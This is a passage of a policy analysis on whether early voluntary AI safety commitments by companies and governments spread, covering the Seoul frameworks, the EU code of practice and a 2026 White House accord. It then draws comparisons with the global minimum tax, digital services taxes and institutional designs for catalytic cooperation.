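But a developer can use all this help and still release a dangerous model. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind expressed support for a pause. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks, points out that these calls depended on companies in several countries, including China, stopping at the same time under verifiable terms. No company promised to move first. Anthropic and OpenAI later held back for a time, as described above, but neither had committed to doing so.

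Knowledge can somewhat reduce what developers give up by exercising restraint. For example, a developer with a proven safeguard may be able to release a model it would otherwise have to withhold.

### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous capabilities, share information about risks and protect model weights from theft. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple followed in July 2024.

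In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no criteria and searched for public evidence, up to the end of 2024, that each company had met them.

| When the companies signed | Number of companies | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | 7 | 69.0% |
| September 2023 | 8 | 44.6% |
| July 2024 (Apple) | 1 | 13.3% |
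| All signatories | 16 | 53.3% |

Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group scored 24 points higher than the second because the commitments already suited its business, though the gap could also mean that later signatories wanted the publicity more than the work. Inflection's result supports the first explanation. The company signed in July but scored only 36.7%, below the September average. The other six July signatories averaged 74.4%, and all six belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers. The ten companies outside the forum averaged 40.7%. The type of company therefore seems to matter more than the date it signed.

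Some promises also suited the later signatories poorly. For example, companies that mostly use other developers' models have few weights of their own to protect.

The scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. Eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero on protecting model weights, but a company may have good security and keep the details private to avoid helping attackers. All sixteen reported what their models could do, which also helps market them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic met the criterion for sharing information with the government.

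We cannot tell from the study how the companies would have behaved without the commitments. It does show that the ease of joining is a poor guide to the ease of complying. The September signatories had more than fifteen months to comply and seven leading companies to copy, but on average they met fewer than half the criteria.

### Promises in Seoul and Beijing

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. They promised to publish frameworks that set thresholds beyond which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) gives the deadline for publishing them as 10 February 2025, when the next summit opened in Paris.

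METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) notes that three of the sixteen companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had released detailed policies before the summit. These three therefore had little left to write. The British and South Korean governments were thus asking the others to promise to adopt a practice that three companies had already tried.

Among Chinese companies, only Zhipu, now called Z.ai, signed the commitments at the Seoul summit, although the organisers had approached others. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including Zhipu, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed a domestic set of AI Safety Commitments. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) compares the two texts. In both, companies promise to test for severe threats, be open about what their models can do, and have internal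 structures responsible for safety. Some of the wording is identical, and Singer concludes that the Seoul commitments probably inspired the Chinese text directly.

The Chinese text adopted the easily copied parts of the Seoul commitments within seven months, despite the geopolitical divide, but it lacks the part closest to restraint, which is the focus on red lines and on what a company will do when it reaches one. Singer suggests that red lines may have seemed too restrictive while the government was promoting AI to boost the economy. The drafters instead added more on data security and on open-source models, in which Chinese companies are especially strong.

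The Chinese companies would have had good reason to sign even if nobody had signed anything in Seoul, so easier drafting was probably not why they did. A think tank under China's industry ministry announced the commitments, and an industry alliance guided by the ministry led the effort. Singer notes that such initiatives usually follow government priorities, and that the same alliance's earlier recommendations became a foundation for regulation.

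In July 2025 five more companies signed the Chinese commitments, for a total of 22. Honor, Vivo, ZTE, Sangfor and Qi An-Xin are best known for phones, telecoms equipment and computer security. None was a leading developer of frontier models, so their signing is little evidence for or against premise 4. It is unclear whether DeepSeek remained a signatory. AI Frontiers reports that it was absent from the second round, while Concordia AI describes the five as joining the original seventeen. The organisers published summaries of 43 practices for carrying out the commitments, but Concordia finds them too general to show what any one company does.

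### Twelve frameworks

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) collects the public versions of every frontier safety framework that companies published under the Seoul commitments or shortly before them, with dates showing when each developer first published.

| Developer | First framework | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | 1 |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | 2 |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | 3 |
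| Naver and Magic | June and July 2024 | 5 |
| Meta, G42, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI (draft), Cohere and Nvidia | 3 to 17 February 2025 | 12 |
| No further developer | By September 2026 | 12 |

Seven of the twelve frameworks appeared within fifteen days, around the Paris deadline. The total then stayed the same for a year and a half. (It does not include the Shanghai laboratory's framework.)

Eight of the twenty Seoul signatories had not published a full frontier AI safety policy. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists 01.AI, Inflection, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu as having published nothing. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on devices such as phones. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute still found no published framework at Zhipu, and it advised Mistral to publish a full one. DeepSeek and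 Alibaba, which never signed in Seoul, had no published framework either.

The effort of writing a commitment is unlikely to explain these gaps, because the examples are free and METR offers help. According to the institute's reviewers, Mistral's leaders play down the risks of frontier AI and sometimes dismiss them, while Zhipu leaves the matter to government guidance. In Hale's terms, Mistral seems to place a low value, *v*, on preventing the harm, and an easier template doesn't raise that value.

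Premise 4 could fail because of the missing developers, depending on what their models can do. Singer considered the best Chinese models close to the frontier in early 2025, and DeepSeek and Alibaba release models that anyone can download. If such models become able to help with a biological attack, twelve careful companies elsewhere could do little to prevent one.

### The EU code of practice

The EU published its code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but developers that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), signing reduces a developer's administrative burden and gives it more legal certainty. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reports that signatories could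 also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines.

These advantages lower the inducement cost, but they come from the regulator, so they are not a catalytic effect of earlier signatures.

Kroet (2025) counted 26 companies among the first to sign, including Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The European Commission listed 28 in April 2026 and 21 by September, not counting xAI, which accepted only the chapter on safety and security. Only obscure firms disappeared from the list. TechInformed noted that the first list contained no Chinese company, and neither later list includes a leading Chinese developer.

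Meta refused to sign the code. Its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, said that the code created legal uncertainties and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Euronews, 2025). Meta did not change its mind even though Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed, and it may have gained a small advantage if the code slowed those companies down.

Of the twelve developers with frameworks, six signed the whole code and xAI signed only the safety chapter. G42, Magic, Meta, Naver and Nvidia are not on the list of signatories. Mistral signed even though its Seoul framework is missing. The code requires developers of the most advanced models to give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office, which helps the regulator. But a company can comply without showing the public anything, in which case later adopters have nothing to copy.

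### The White House accord of 2026

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (listed as SpaceX in later reports) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence at a meeting with President Trump. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" is the president's preferred name for AI in general.

The safety accord that Trump and six AI companies signed is voluntary. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists internal controls, audits and board oversight among its terms. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project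 optimism and police yourselves."

To put the accord into practice, the companies have promised to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Stan reports that control standards and board reviews are to follow in January. These dates make progress easier to check than under the 2023 commitments, which had no monitoring system.

Five of the six companies had also signed the 2023 commitments. The sixth, xAI, had received an F from the Future of Life Institute in July, so the accord reached a company with a weak record. All six signed on the same day, so none had to risk going first. They probably also wanted the goodwill of a president who supports building data centres quickly. Meta's decision to sign fits this explanation, since the company had refused to sign the European code a year earlier.

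The accord's main terms concern oversight. An auditor may find that a company's safeguards are too weak, but the company still decides whether to hold the model back. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering making the accord binding, which might limit that choice.

### Substance or form

The December edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) records which elements appear in each of the twelve companies' frameworks. The table separates the three developers that published before the Seoul summit from the nine that followed, to show whether the later frameworks copied the demanding parts.

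| Element | First three developers | Later nine |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards for released models | 3 | 9 |
| Oversight of the policy itself | 3 | 9 |
| Security for model weights | 3 | 8 |
| Thresholds for dangerous capabilities | 3 | 6 |
| Conditions for halting release | 3 | 6 |
| Conditions for halting development | 3 | 5 |
| Tests that bring out a model's full capabilities | 3 | 4 |

METR drew up its original list from the first three frameworks, so it means little that those three include every item. The differences within the right-hand column are more informative. Nearly all the later developers promised to secure their weights, which are valuable company property. Fewer promised to stop development or to test in a way that might reveal unwelcome capabilities.

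*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored all twelve against 65 criteria adapted from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored 34%, OpenAI 33% and Google DeepMind 20%. The later nine ranged from Cohere's 8% to G42's 24% and averaged about 16%. The evaluators come from SaferAI, which had helped G42. Google DeepMind scored only 12% on risk governance, less than most of the companies that followed it, so going early did not guarantee quality.

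A company that copied, for each criterion, the best provision adopted by any of the twelve companies would score 54%, three times the median of 18%. These provisions are all public, so copying the words would take almost no effort. Some companies may have thought the criteria unsuitable, but the gap suggests that companies hesitated mainly over what they would have to do after publishing the provisions, a burden that earlier adopters had not removed.

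Anthropic's and Meta's frameworks show what a later adopter can share with an early mover and where it can differ. The 2025 version of Anthropic's framework sets a threshold for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use weapons of mass destruction. Meta asks whether a model would "uniquely enable" one of its threat scenarios, such as a small group with little skill completing complex laboratory work. Under that wording, a model might not meet Meta's test if it helped no more than a rival's model did.

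The Future of Life Institute credits Anthropic's framework with commitments to third-party audits. It advises Meta to set up a way of auditing its own framework.

Meta's first framework did include the most expensive promise, which was to stop development if a model reaches critical risk and Meta cannot reduce the danger. But by July 2026, according to the institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided their pledges to pause unilaterally. Some had made pausing depend on what competitors did.

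xAI retreated sooner. Its February 2025 draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, which the final August version omitted. Grok 4, which xAI released in July, had already exceeded the draft's cybersecurity thresholds. The Future of Life Institute (2025) reported that xAI, in a survey response, described its framework as substantially implemented. In 2026, the institute's reviewers found that no procedure connected xAI's thresholds to its release decisions.

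Zhu finds a similar drift across the industry. In twelve revisions by seven developers, 75% of the significant changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. For example, OpenAI replaced a rule against releasing high-risk models with one that allows release with safeguards. Google DeepMind had defined one threshold partly by a doubling of the pace of AI research, but later dropped the number. The developers also added 173 new commitments, and the latest revisions at Google DeepMind and Meta strengthened slightly more existing commitments than they weakened. The exact percentages are uncertain because language models did much of the study's coding and no second person checked it independently.

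Early and late frameworks have thus become more alike partly because the early movers lowered their own standards. Zhu estimates that when companies explained a revision, they left 30% of the significant changes unmentioned, and for another 34% they named only the general area or left out the direction of the change. A company that copies the current text of a rival's framework may therefore copy a weakened promise without knowing that a stronger one came before it.

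### Costs, deadlines and legal duties

Earlier examples probably helped companies write their frameworks but do not explain when they published them. If companies had published because each new framework made the next one easier to write, we would expect the dates to be more spread out. Granovetter's model showed that a chain of adoption can also produce a sudden jump, but seven companies can hardly have planned and written their frameworks in response to one another in fifteen days. The Paris deadline explains the timing much better. It also explains why publication stopped afterwards, when the examples were still available but the pressure had passed.

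The early movers may still have made the deadline possible. Three companies had shown that a developer could publish a framework and stay in business, which may have made it look reasonable for governments to ask for frameworks in Seoul. This would be a catalytic effect that worked through the organisers. The order of events fits this explanation, although the governments might have asked for something similar anyway.

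Legal duties have become more important since late 2025. Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework on 19 December 2025, and xAI dated a new version of its framework 30 December, two days before California's SB 53 took effect. The Future of Life Institute links the fuller frameworks of 2026 to approaching American and European deadlines. Even Meta, which had rejected the EU code, published a much longer framework in April 2026, with 57 new commitments by Zhu's count.

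A legal duty can also give companies a reason to do less, if it requires less than they had already promised. Microsoft had promised to discuss improvements to its framework every six months. In February 2026 it changed this to every twelve months, saying it was "adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations". The EU code requires a review at least once a year.

So far these laws have led companies with existing frameworks to revise them, but have not added a thirteenth developer to Zhu's list. California and the EU have limited influence over a company that earns most of its money elsewhere. The Chinese government has far more influence over DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu. Its industry ministry has already backed one set of commitments that all three signed. Adding thresholds to those commitments would probably do more to close the gap than further signatures from companies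 with no frontier model.

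## Early action on distributional harms

A careful developer makes everyone a little safer, including its rivals. But if a government taxes that developer to support the people its products put out of work, the developer's owners lose what the workers gain. An earlier tax in another country does not reduce this conflict, because the second tax takes as much from the owners as it would have without the first.

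The first government to raise its tax may also lose business to those that haven't. Suppose ten countries each host 100 units of company profits and tax them at 5%. When a country raises its rate to 15%, companies move half of their profits there to the countries still charging 5%, divided equally among them.

| Countries already charging 15% | Revenue from staying at 5% | Revenue from moving to 15% |
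|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 7.5 |
| 4 | 6.7 | 7.5 |
| 5 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| 9 | 27.5 | 15 |

The increases stop at five countries, at which point a sixth would gain nothing by following. If all ten acted together, each would receive 15, but a country that stayed out while the other nine acted would receive 27.5.

There are three reasons to expect better. Tax offices can reuse each other's forms, software and legal texts. Higher taxes abroad leave companies with fewer places to go, so a tax at home is less likely to drive them away. In the example this helps only the last country, but it could help others sooner. Early measures can also create their own defenders, as Hale expects in climate policy. Workers will resist losing their retraining, and a finance ministry will resist losing revenue it depends on, although the companies that pay the tax will organise against it.

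### The global minimum tax

The global minimum tax is meant to remove the gain from staying out. More than 130 jurisdictions backed an outline of it in 2021 at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The tax is meant to ensure that multinationals with annual revenue above €750 million pay at least 15% on their profits wherever they operate.

Suppose a company earns $100 million in a country that taxes it at 5%. The host country has the first claim on the missing $10 million, through a domestic top-up tax. If it doesn't collect the money, the country where the company has its headquarters can. If that country doesn't either, a backstop rule lets other countries where the company operates collect it. The company pays $15 million in each case, so the host cannot attract it by charging less and only gives $10 million to other governments. (The real rules exempt some profit, depending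 on the company's physical assets and payroll.)

Tax Notes explains that the headquarters rule would be unstable by itself, because companies might move to countries without it and adopters would then be tempted to drop it. The backstop makes such a move pointless for a company that still does business in adopting countries. Nearly all the profit of large multinationals based in the G7 countries belongs to groups with a subsidiary in another G7 country, so a few large adopters can tax most of it.

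In the ten-country example, these rules would cut the last holdout's revenue from 27.5 to 5, while joining would still bring in 15. This effect is catalytic, but it comes from the design of the rules rather than from earlier adopters' experience.

Participation has grown roughly as expected from the tax's design. *Strategic Incentives for Adopting the Global Minimum Tax* (Cui, 2024) cites figures from the accounting firm PwC showing that 21 European countries and four others had final laws at the start of 2024. *Global Minimum Tax Shortfall Undercuts OECD’s Own Selling Points* (Michel, 2026) reports that about 55 of the original 140 or so jurisdictions had started to implement the tax by August 2026. However, an EU directive required all 27 member states to legislate, so some of them may have adopted the tax only because they had to.

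Ireland long attracted multinationals with low taxes, but its government now expects the higher rate to bring in €5 billion in 2027 and €3 billion a year in the longer term, according to the Irish Times' *OECD ‘top-up’ corporate tax to deliver €5bn boost to exchequer next year* (2026). EU law required Ireland to adopt the system but let it choose whether to collect the top-up itself. Declining would not have saved the companies any money, so Ireland had an obvious reason to collect it.

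The OECD estimates that the global minimum tax raised €79 billion to €109 billion worldwide in its first year, or 2.4% to 3.4% of all corporate tax receipts, according to Euronext's *OECD says global minimum tax boosted revenue not job losses*. Michel, who works at the Cato Institute and opposes the tax, points out that this is about a third of what the OECD projected in 2023.

The tax should also weaken the incentive to move profits. The OECD (2026) expects it to narrow the differences between countries' effective tax rates by 19% to 25% and to reduce profit shifting by 23% to 45%.

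The OECD compared companies just above the tax's revenue threshold with companies just below it, and found no significant fall in investment or employment among the taxed companies in the first year. This comparison can show whether the tax made companies invest less, but not whether they moved investment from the countries that acted first to countries without the tax. Michel thinks a year is too short to judge, and calculates from other research that the increase in tax rates could eventually reduce investment by about 8%.

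Later adopters can also reuse administrative work. EY (2026) describes an OECD toolkit that guides tax administrations through the whole process of implementing the tax. The toolkit probably saves a small tax office much effort, but its effect on adoption is hard to separate from the appeal of the revenue.

Cui doubts that a critical mass of adopters makes further adoption inevitable. When host countries collect the top-up, the companies of a country with many multinationals pay more to foreign governments. Cui argues that most such countries would be better off leaving the system, that the backstop is too weak to stop them, and that the system could therefore unravel. The backstop also raises almost no money if it works as a threat, so each country may prefer to free-ride while others pay to run it.

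### An exemption for the largest holdout

The United States was an early mover. It has had its own minimum tax on its companies' foreign profits since 2017 and was a leading sponsor of the 2021 agreement, but it never adopted the agreed rules. In 2023, House Republicans proposed retaliating against countries that used those rules to tax American companies.

In January 2026, the participating countries agreed to exempt groups with American parent companies from both the headquarters rule and the backstop. According to Mayer Brown's *OECD Pillar Two Side by Side System and New Safe Harbors* (2026), the justification was that existing American law taxes these groups robustly enough. Host countries can still charge the groups' subsidiaries a domestic top-up tax.

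The threat to tax profits that a holdout leaves untaxed therefore works best against countries that cannot threaten worse in return. The exemption also weakens the pressure on low-tax hosts, because if such a country leaves an American subsidiary's profits untaxed, no other country can now collect the difference under those two rules, although the United States may tax some of it. Michel sees little harm in this, because American companies already faced higher taxes when the system began.

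The exemption matters for AI because many leading developers are American. Michel notes that the minimum tax falls most heavily on profits from intangible assets, which would include an AI model that a company licenses abroad. The exemption for physical assets could shelter some of the profits of a company with large data centres. A developer that makes no profit would owe no top-up tax.

### Taxes on digital services

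A digital services tax takes a share of the revenue that large online companies earn from users in a country, even if they have no office there. Around 30 countries have introduced one, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Canada's Digital Services Tax Act*. Britain, France, Italy, Spain and Austria together collected about $3.6 billion in 2025 and $13.1 billion since 2020, according to *2026 Status of Key Digital Services Taxes* by CCIA, a technology industry association that considers the taxes discriminatory.

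The first laws gave other governments a text to copy and showed that the tax could raise money, which may have helped it spread to 30 countries. But a tax that falls mainly on large foreign companies appeals to many governments even without an example to follow.

The United States then made the tax much harder to keep. In June 2025, Canada announced that it would repeal its tax so that trade talks with Washington could resume. CTV News' *Canada U-turn leaves Europe in the lurch on US tech taxes* reports that India had halted its 6% tax on online advertising two months earlier, also during trade talks. Malaysia and other Southeast Asian countries agreed not to tax American social media platforms, according to Bloomberg Government's *It's Time to Abandon Digital Services Taxes for a Superior System* (2026), an opinion article that opposes such taxes. In June 2026, President Trump threatened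 a 100% tariff on imports from any country that taxes American companies' digital services, according to ABC News' *Trump threatens 100% tax on European imports* (2026).

Copying another country's tax law does not reduce the cost of a tariff. The thirty countries also lacked the protection that Granovetter's rioters got from their numbers, because the United States could negotiate with each country separately.

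Whether a country keeps its tax probably depends more on its ability to withstand American pressure than on how long it has had the tax. The five European countries still had their taxes in July 2026, but India gave up a tax that it had also collected for years. The revenue may have created defenders for the tax. Italy's revenue rose by 90% between 2021 and 2024, to more than $530 million, according to CTV News.

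Trade talks can even give governments a reason to adopt a tax they don't intend to keep. Moroses (2026), in *Digital Services Taxes May Give Leverage In US Trade Deals*, reports that experts expect countries to offer to drop their taxes in exchange for better terms. Those terms are a private benefit of adopting the tax, but the government gets them by giving it up.

These taxes mostly target advertising, social media and online marketplaces, so they may miss much of what AI companies earn. A tax on AI revenue would probably meet the same resistance from the US government. In October 2026, governments asked the OECD for a plan to continue its work on taxing the digital economy, according to Law360's *Countries Want OECD Plan To Tax Digital Economy*. A common plan might protect these governments better than 30 separate taxes did.

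### Displaced workers and unpaid authors

How much early action could help displaced workers in other countries depends on who pays for the support. A government that funds retraining from general taxation gives companies little reason to leave, and most of the benefit stays in that country. If it evaluates its courses properly, other governments can copy those that work and avoid the failures. Tuition still costs them as much per worker, so they save on design but not on delivery, as they would with a shared safety policy.

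A levy on companies that replace staff with AI is harder for one country to sustain alone. Suppose a company saves $10 million a year by replacing its call-centre staff, and the government charges it $3 million a year to support the people it replaced. If serving the same customers from a neighbouring country without a levy would cost an extra $2 million a year, the company will leave. If the neighbour introduces the same levy and the next-best location without one costs an extra $4 million, the company will stay and pay the levy. The neighbour's levy thus helps the first country keep its own, but the neighbour gives up the business it could have attracted.

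Public concern could lead many governments to help workers at about the same time, even if earlier programmes had not made it easier. Participants in an expert discussion summarised in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) identified job loss as a primary concern among Western publics. Evidence of a catalytic effect would be a later programme that cost less to run, or placed more people in work, because its designers had learned from an earlier one.

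Early movers could also lower part of the cost of requiring payment for training data (the text, images and other material from which AI models learn). The first country to make developers pay authors would need a register of works, a standard licence and a method for dividing the money. The next country could copy all of these, but developers would still have to pay each new group of authors.

An early mover's bargaining power would depend on how easily developers could replace its material. If ten countries publish similar English-language news and one starts charging, a developer can train on news from the other nine. As more countries charge, free material becomes scarcer, so the remaining countries could charge more. But the last few could instead attract AI companies by letting them train for free. A country whose language is spoken nowhere else may be able to charge without waiting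 for others, provided developers want to serve its speakers.

### What poorer countries asked for

Many poorer countries worry more about whether they will share in the gains from AI at all than about how to tax them. Delegations from 163 countries attended the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. Tanner and colleagues report that in the consultations beforehand, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first.

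The UN's scientific panel on AI had just reported that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%, leaving about 10% for all other countries.

The Group of 77 (2026), a bloc of developing countries that spoke together with China, asked for permanent support for universities, regulators and other institutions, along with voluntary financing and technology transfer. The South Centre's *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) went further by calling for mandatory knowledge sharing and technology transfer. The centre, an intergovernmental policy organisation of developing countries, also called for a Global Fund on AI, a just transition for workers, and the treatment of training data as a "sovereign resource" from which developing countries benefit fairly. According to CADE,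 civil society groups proposed a "CERN for AI", a public computing facility open to researchers from developing countries.

These requests differ in how much one contribution would help the next contributor.

| Request | What an early contribution leaves for later contributors |
|---|---|
| Money for AI infrastructure | A working fund, but the money itself is gone |
| A shared computing facility | Buildings, staff and procedures, but researchers use up the computing time |
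| Support for institutions and skills | Teaching materials and people who can train others |
| Open models | A model that anyone can copy and adapt |

Open models are the closest example of Hale's increasing returns, because a developer that releases one saves every country the cost of training something similar. Participants in a discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues suggested that China has helped other countries build capacity more through open models than through diplomatic commitments. But open models also reach people who would misuse them, so wider access can increase the risk of collective harm.

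If the United States and China compete for partners, they might also offer more generous access. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed a year earlier. Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to secure supply chains for chips, AI and minerals, had 24 signatories by the end of June.

So far, neither side offers much. Participants described the Chinese organisation as more about appearances than clear commitments, and noted that few African countries had signed. Pax Silica planned three agreements, each worth between $1 million and $50 million, for a system to speed up shipments, starting with a pilot in Panama. Tanner and colleagues report no evidence that either side's offer made the other's cheaper or larger.

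Access can also come with conditions. After the American government held up the release of Anthropic's Fable 5, many Pax Silica members wanted reassurance that they would keep their access to American frontier models. A country that builds its hospitals' software on a foreign model has more to lose from such a decision than one that never had access.

### Who writes the standards

A safety standard can also shift costs and power from one country to another. Blomquist and colleagues warn that great powers might contribute to AI safety through standards that mainly serve their own interests and preserve their technological lead. Such a standard could make everyone safer and still leave poorer countries with a larger share of the costs.

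A country that joins late can lose the savings from copying a foreign standard if the standard fits it badly. Suppose writing its own rules would cost the country 5 and copying the standard costs 2. If the standard's safety tests ignore the languages people speak there, for example, fixing this may cost another 4, bringing the total to 6, more than the country would have spent writing its own rules. The country could copy only the parts that fit, but companies would then have one more set of differences to track.

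The South Centre proposes "interoperability, not uniformity", which would let countries keep different rules that work together. It also wants developing countries to have a real part in setting standards, safety approaches and evaluation methods. The Group of 77 argued that AI governance cannot succeed if only those with the most advanced technology shape it.

The minimum tax suggests that later adopters may have to accept unfavorable rules. The United States had its own system before the agreement and enough power to win recognition for it, but the rules may push poorer countries to compete in areas where they are weaker. Tax Foundation's *Pillar Two Unintended Consequences* argues that governments that can no longer compete with low tax rates will offer subsidies instead, which many low-income countries cannot afford.

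Countries that dislike one set of rules can try to write another. According to the Tax Justice Network's *The State of Tax Justice 2026* (2026), governments are due to agree the final text of a UN tax convention in 2027, which will create new structures for setting tax rules. The Tax Justice Network campaigns for such changes and calls this an unprecedented opportunity. A second forum could slow the spread of the OECD's rules, because undecided governments may wait for better terms.

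AI standards could divide in the same way. Participants in the July discussion thought that the United States and China might split over standards for AI agents. A country that trades with both might then have to meet two standards, and new adopters of one would do little to reduce its cost of meeting the other. Drafting standards with later adopters from the start would be slower, but might make the standards less costly for them to adopt. The UN dialogue currently has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

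## Institutional designs that help participation spread

Hale describes a catalytic institution as one that gets early movers started and then makes their action as useful as possible to those who follow. Hale's main example is the Paris Agreement. Hale contrasts catalytic institutions with conventional treaties such as the Kyoto Protocol, which fix what each member must contribute and try to penalise those that fall short.

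Hale doesn't expect catalytic institutions to be enough everywhere. If too few actors will start alone, if early movers don't make it much easier for others to follow, or if participation stalls before it reaches the next actor's threshold, governments still need collective agreements, penalties or benefits reserved for members. AI safety has all three problems in some areas, so these conventional designs matter too.

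### Flexible pledges renewed on a schedule

A flexible pledge lets each actor decide what to promise, which lowers *c* to a level that actor is willing to accept. A fixed minimum would exclude those prepared to take only a small step. Negotiators would also tend to set that minimum at a level the least willing of them can accept, whereas a flexible system lets the keenest members promise more.

Repeated rounds of commitments matter because costs and preferences change. A developer that refused outside testing in 2024 might accept it in 2027, when more assessors are available. Hale points out that countries can update individual pledges faster than they can renegotiate a treaty. World trade talks also came in rounds. The early rounds helped multinational companies expand, and those companies then became a powerful constituency for opening markets further.

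The Seoul commitments of 2024 were flexible pledges that let each company write its own framework and choose its own thresholds. But they had only one deadline, and companies stopped publishing frameworks soon after it passed. A second deadline might have prompted a few more to publish, or at least drawn attention to those that hadn't. The EU code's yearly reviews don't do this, because they apply only to companies that have already signed.

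The usual objection to pledges is that actors promise what they would have done anyway. Under the Paris Agreement, each new pledge should be more ambitious than the last. AI developers have no equivalent rule, and many revisions to their safety frameworks have weakened earlier promises. Governments could ask every company that revises its framework to list each weakened promise and give a reason. This would not stop companies from weakening their promises, but later adopters would at least know about it.

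Flexible pledges survive departures well. After the United States announced in 2017 that it would leave the Paris Agreement, every other major emitter reaffirmed its commitment. Hale argues that countries had promised only what they were willing to do anyway, so one country's failure gave the others no new reason to shirk.

### Shared tests and technical assistance

Technical assistance also lowers *c*, but Hale separates help that pays for one action from help that makes later actions cheaper. Aid for a single wind farm is the first kind, and the amount needed depends on the recipient's inducement cost. Teaching officials to run energy auctions is the second, because it makes every later wind farm easier to build. In AI, the equivalent choice is between paying for one audit and training local auditors.

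Governments share testing methods through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which they founded in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members could spare developers many repeated tests by accepting each other's results. If ten governments each wanted the same test of the same model, the developer would need to go through it only once. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) explain in *International Agreements on AI Safety* that accepting other institutes' results will probably be necessary, because an institute may be able to run the most intrusive tests only on models built in its own country.

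The British and American institutes have jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI. China had no official national institute in early 2025, but researchers had identified five Chinese institutions that together did similar work. One of them, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, later tested models with Britain's free software.

Assistance can also raise *v*. In Hale's example, a country that learns how climate change will affect it then cares more about preventing it. For AI, Scholefield and colleagues cite Luca Righetti's proposal to start with evidence that would convince policymakers, such as a randomised trial of whether AI enables non-experts to make a biological weapon, and work backwards to a practical test. Such evidence might persuade a developer whose leaders doubt the danger, which an easier template cannot do.

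But current tests cannot show that a model is safe, as the British institute has said of its own evaluations. Small changes in the wording of a question can alter a model's score. Righetti adds that answering biology questions correctly doesn't mean a model can help someone build a weapon. Under mutual recognition, if one institute overlooked a danger, the nine governments that relied on its result would overlook it too.

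### Public reporting and peer review

In February 2025 the OECD launched a voluntary reporting framework for the Hiroshima code of conduct, which the G7 agreed in 2023 for developers of advanced AI. Companies answer a common set of questions about how they manage risks, and the OECD publishes their answers. Later adopters can read how others handled the same problem, which lowers *c*. Public comparison can also raise *b* by improving the reputation of careful companies and embarrassing careless ones.

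Hale finds that reviews can help countries learn as well as catch those that break their promises. Expert committees under the Montreal Protocol were particularly good at helping countries learn, but countries have not been shown to learn much from earlier reviews in the UN climate process. The difference may be who does the reviewing. Engineers who have replaced a refrigerant can tell other engineers what went wrong, while a general report on national policy contains little that engineers can use.

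Peer review is more demanding than a questionnaire because somebody else examines the company's answers. Rival developers have the expertise to do this, but they may want to find fault, or to go easy on a company that will soon review them. Government institutes could review the technical answers instead, with access to evidence that the company won't publish.

Some advocates wanted the Paris Agreement to grade countries' pledges, but governments refused. Hale takes their refusal as a sign that rankings have power. This fits the experiments, in which players who expected grades pledged more. Outsiders can still assign grades once the reports exist. The Future of Life Institute already grades AI companies, and such comparisons are fairer when every company answers the same questions.

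Reporting is weakest against those who do not want to cooperate, because a developer that never fills in the questionnaire gives reviewers nothing to examine. Hale expects public goals to work mainly by helping people who already support them. For example, an engineer whose company has publicly promised outside testing has a stronger argument when a manager wants to skip it.

### Tax credits, purchasing and prizes

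Governments can also subsidize safety research. Arbel proposes a tax credit modelled on the American Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which rewarded research on rare diseases. Arbel argues that drug companies already had plenty of money, but the credit changed where they spent additional money. Regulators approved hundreds of new drugs for rare diseases in the following decades.

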